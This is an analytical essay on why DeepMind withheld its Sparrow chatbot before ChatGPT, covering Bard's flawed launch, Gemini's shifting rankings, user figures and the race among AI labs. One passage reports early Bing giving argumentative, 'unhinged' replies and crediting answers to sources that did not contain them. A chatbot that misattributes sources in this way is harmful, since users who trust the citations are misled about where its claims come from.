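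The passages they quote are more useful on motive. Mallaby writes that after consumers took to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", which implies that DeepMind had earlier had reasons to go slowly. He attributes both its slow start and its later sprint to forces that Hassabis and his colleagues at Google could not control. The Chip Letter calls this plausible but perhaps also convenient, and suggests that Mallaby may have grown a little too close to Hassabis during their interviews. The caution is fair, because Mallaby's explanation also spares Hassabis from having to defend his decision.

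### What became of Sparrow

There is no public record that the private beta took place, and neither DeepMind nor Google ever announced a trial. DeepMind might still have run a small one under a confidentiality agreement.

Google gave that kind of trial to Bard instead. In January 2023 its employees intensively tested "Apprentice Bard" and other chatbots, according to EncycloReader. It is unclear from the site whether Sparrow was among them. In February Google gave Bard to outside "trusted testers", much as Hassabis had suggested for Sparrow. The first version of Bard ran on LaMDA, so it was not a renamed Sparrow.

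DeepMind shifted its effort to a new model. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, another review of Mallaby's biography, reports that Pichai demanded that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model, which eventually became Gemini.

Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind when it released Gemini, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory now, both co-wrote the Sparrow paper. This overlap does not show that Google reused Sparrow's rules, training conversations or reward models, and no public account traces any of these into Bard or Gemini. Similar features do not settle the question either, because OpenAI's WebGPT was citing web pages before Sparrow was, and by 2023 every major laboratory was using RLHF.

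## Whether Google's caution was costly or right

Critics of Google's caution with chatbots usually object that it lost the company business, while defenders point to the faults of the chatbots that other companies released. Hassabis has since raised the concern that ChatGPT started a race that left too little time for careful work. Waiting could have hurt Google's business but still protected the public, or it could have protected nobody because a competitor released a chatbot anyway.

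### What waiting cost Google

Google's first visible losses came when it stopped waiting and hurried to announce a chatbot. It announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing with ChatGPT functions. In a promotional clip, Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004, as Coulter and Bensinger of Reuters reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. Reuters pointed out the error just before Google's launch event on the Wednesday. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

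The wrong answer was only one cause. Google's event gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of Google Search, while Microsoft said its new Bing was already public. The analyst Gil Luria told Reuters that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting the technology into its search product, then rushed to catch up. An investor whose firm held shares in both companies thought the worry might be overblown, because Bing was still far behind Google at search.

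Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said such mistakes were the reason Google had hesitated. He did not want to release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things" (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). This is a fair defence of the earlier delay, but it doesn't explain why Google was so badly prepared when the delay ended. Google started outside testing of Bard only in the week of the announcement.

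Google then merged DeepMind and Google Brain on 20 April. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called the merger the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. Pichai told staff that a single team with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Jeff Dean's first task as chief scientist was a series of models that could handle more than text. Hassabis wrote of "greater speed" and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

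The merger might have made sense even without ChatGPT, since Alphabet had been paying two laboratories to build separate chatbots. DeepMind gave up more than Google did. It lost its status as a separate company, and Hassabis took charge of consumer products, which he had previously spent less time on.

Google caught up for a while. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed every competitor in late 2025 and that OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency like the one ChatGPT had caused at Google three years earlier. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind again. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and missed three deadlines. Its best released model ranked below those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

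Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the same index in late October, although only selected users had access to it, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). In November the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked that newer model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google went from first to well behind and back within a year, so a decision made in 2022 has not shut it out.

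The setback of 2026 also had a more recent cause. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had not given enough priority to coding, and one dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If that is right, ChatGPT did some of its damage indirectly, by keeping Google focused on chat, where it had already lost.

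Google's loss is clearer in the number of people using its chatbot. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 and more than a billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) put the gain over the year at about 350 million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion users, but counted them weekly rather than monthly.

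OpenAI's lead is probably much larger than 1.2 to 1, because Google's monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month. Suppose that 500 million of a billion monthly users come every week and the other 500 million come once a month. Only about 120 million of the occasional users would come in any given week, so the weekly count would be about 620 million. Google's real weekly figure could be higher or lower than this, but it cannot exceed the monthly one.

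Google's wider business has not suffered in the same way. Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Li, 2026, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*), up from about $69 billion in the same quarter of 2022. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well without the best model because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on having the best model. So Google probably lost the lead in chatbots by waiting, and has not regained it, but it could withstand that loss better than a smaller company could have.

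### Whether Sparrow could have been ChatGPT

The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT*, a newsletter article written soon after the TIME interview, argued that the popularity and investor interest OpenAI had gained could have been DeepMind's. Sparrow came first, and its web search should have made it the better source of facts. But the public couldn't use Sparrow, and most people care about whether they can use an AI system rather than the research behind it.

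Hassabis gave this argument some support in a 2026 interview with the YouTuber Cleo Abram. He said OpenAI deserved its success for scaling up its system and releasing it, but "we had sort of fairly equivalent systems at the time" (Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*). The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022* turned this into the stronger claim that every major laboratory had something like ChatGPT and OpenAI was only bolder. Hassabis did not name Sparrow, and he may have been thinking of LaMDA as well. No published test compares Sparrow or LaMDA with the first ChatGPT.

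Even if the underlying models were about equally capable, Sparrow was a much narrower product, built for factual questions. Its limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, would also have ruled out summarising a long document. Hassabis told Abram that the laboratories knew their systems' flaws so well that they did not realise people would still find the systems useful, and he mentioned summarising and brainstorming as examples.

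Meta's experience also suggests that an early release would not have been enough. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in the United States almost four months before ChatGPT came out, but it never attracted comparable interest. DeepMind would probably have needed a broader assistant, trained on writing and coding tasks as well as questions. It could have tried to build one from Chinchilla, but that would have been a different project from Sparrow.

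OpenAI did not foresee the demand either. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool among its employees on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the service reached a million users within five days. It would be harsh to blame DeepMind for not foreseeing demand that OpenAI's own staff underestimated.

A wrong technical forecast, rather than caution, may also partly explain why DeepMind fell behind. Hidden Forces' *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Mallaby, covers Hassabis's early scepticism about language models. The LessWrong *Book review* says that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much these models would improve with more data and computing power, and fell behind for a while as a result. A company with no safety concerns would have lost the same ground if it had made the same mistake.

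### What harm the delay prevented

Other companies soon released chatbots with the problems Google had worried about. In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew it within days after scientists complained that it wrote convincing but false text. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and also made things up.

Microsoft's new Bing had similar trouble in a promotional demonstration. An executive asked it for the main points of the latest earnings report from Gap, the clothing company, and a comparison with Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, later checked the answers, according to Gordon.

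| Item | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap's adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap's sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits | A decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon's operating margin | 20.7% | 19.4% (adjusted) |

CNN found that Bing also credited answers to sources that did not contain the information. Early users got argumentative and "unhinged" replies, and Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions. Bing is the closest public comparison for Sparrow, since both searched the web and cited what they found. Its errors suggest that DeepMind was right to think citations needed more work, and that a public Sparrow would have had embarrassing failures too.

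It is harder to show that keeping Sparrow private protected anyone. News reports of wrong answers do not show how many people acted on those answers or were hurt. ChatGPT also followed so soon that another chatbot could mislead the people Sparrow might have misled. Releasing Sparrow might even have done some good by drawing a few of them to a chatbot that let them check its sources.

Google's size gave it a better argument for caution. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's research vice president Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that the company should not yet let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He thought it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). A chatbot built into Google Search could have reached billions of people at once, including many who wanted reliable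 facts and had not chosen to experiment with AI, while OpenAI's website reached people who sought it out. This is a stronger reason to keep a chatbot out of Google's main products than to refuse a small separate trial.

The main argument against waiting is that developers cannot find all of a chatbot's faults by themselves. Hassabis now accepts this, and told Abram that developers cannot fully understand their systems until they have been "stress tested by millions of people", however good their internal tests are. Microsoft defended Bing's mistakes similarly, saying that it expected errors during the preview and needed feedback to improve. Hassabis also thought it was better for society to get used to AI gradually than to meet a far more powerful system all at once.

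Public use exposes hostile replies faster than plausible errors. A user can post a screenshot of a hostile reply within minutes but may never notice a plausible false number, and then the developer gets no feedback. Bing's false figures about Gap went unnoticed for days, even though Microsoft had presented them at a public event and anyone could look up the right ones. Such errors are the most likely to mislead people, and developers still need paid checkers to find them.

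A developer can also run a large test without opening it to the whole public. Ten thousand invited users who each held 100 conversations would produce a million conversations, enough to expose rare faults that a study of Sparrow's size would miss. Invited users may be less hostile than the public, and some attacks would appear only after a full launch. Still, DeepMind would have learned far more from a trial of that size than from its study, and would have put far fewer people at risk than ChatGPT's launch did. In terms of harm, the private beta that Hassabis was considering in January 2023 looks better than the secrecy before it or Bard's hurried launch a few weeks later.

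### Whether one company could slow the race

Google's restraint did not stop OpenAI, which seems to have been watching another competitor, Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) bases its account of the launch on four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible, and they had about two weeks to do it. According to the Atlantic passage that Willison quotes, many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched.

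Anthropic did have a chatbot. The company had trained the first version of Claude early in 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back for safety research. The false part of the rumour, according to Mallaby's account as relayed by the LessWrong review, was that Anthropic was about to release it. Anthropic's restraint failed because a competitor believed the rumour and rushed out its own chatbot.

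This kind of restraint lasts only while each company expects the others to wait. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which everyone would accept the cautious course if they could rely on everyone else to take it. Better information can solve an assurance problem, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by abandoning caution whatever the other does. If Anthropic had convinced OpenAI that no launch was coming, OpenAI might have held ChatGPT until the spring. But OpenAI was already considering a March launch, so the delay might have been only about four months.

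A few months' delay is not much, but restraint before November 2022 had probably held the race back for longer. Google's researchers had wanted to give the public some access to Meena in 2020. If executives had agreed and people had liked it, the race might have begun two years earlier. Several laboratories held back during that time, so no single one can take the credit for the delay.

After ChatGPT launched, the incentives for gradualism that Mallaby described were gone, and waiting became much harder to justify inside any company. Five months later, around the time of the merger, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn", according to the *Book review*. OpenAI and Microsoft would not have stopped if Google had stayed out, so Hassabis could only choose whether Google joined the race or fell behind.

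Mallaby called AI safety a "collective action problem" in Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?* (2026). He argued that the world is no safer if two laboratories are careful and three are not. This slightly overstates the case, because a careful laboratory still avoids the harm its own product would have done, and it can publish methods that others adopt, as DeepMind did with Sparrow's rules. But Mallaby is right that a single company cannot slow its competitors by holding back.

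According to Mallaby, Hassabis would prefer rules that bind everyone, because he does not want to limit himself while others get ahead. Mallaby says Hassabis came up with the idea for the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023. Later summits moved away from safety. In a June 2026 conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis was still worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that could keep up with them.

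His regrets have grown more explicit over the years. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and built more systems like AlphaFold, according to The Times of India. He told Abram that ideally the best scientists would work together, as physicists do at the European laboratory CERN, and take perhaps a decade or two longer to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. At a London event, he said that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Forget the chatbot wars*.

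Hassabis wishes AI had stayed in the laboratory longer, but he also says nobody can understand a system properly until millions of people have used it. He could hold both views if he wanted longer research followed by a gradual release. He made all of these remarks while running one of the main competitors in AI, so he gave up little by making them. His suggestion of a safety summit is better evidence that he meant them.

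Mallaby's book leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, but the LessWrong reviewer was not convinced. The reviewer points out that hostile governments have agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that much of the book's own evidence traces the AI race to the choices of a few people, above all Altman and Elon Musk. ChatGPT's launch fits the reviewer's reading, because one executive's reaction to a rumour decided its timing. The launch is weaker evidence of whether the other laboratories would have waited much longer if he had reacted differently.
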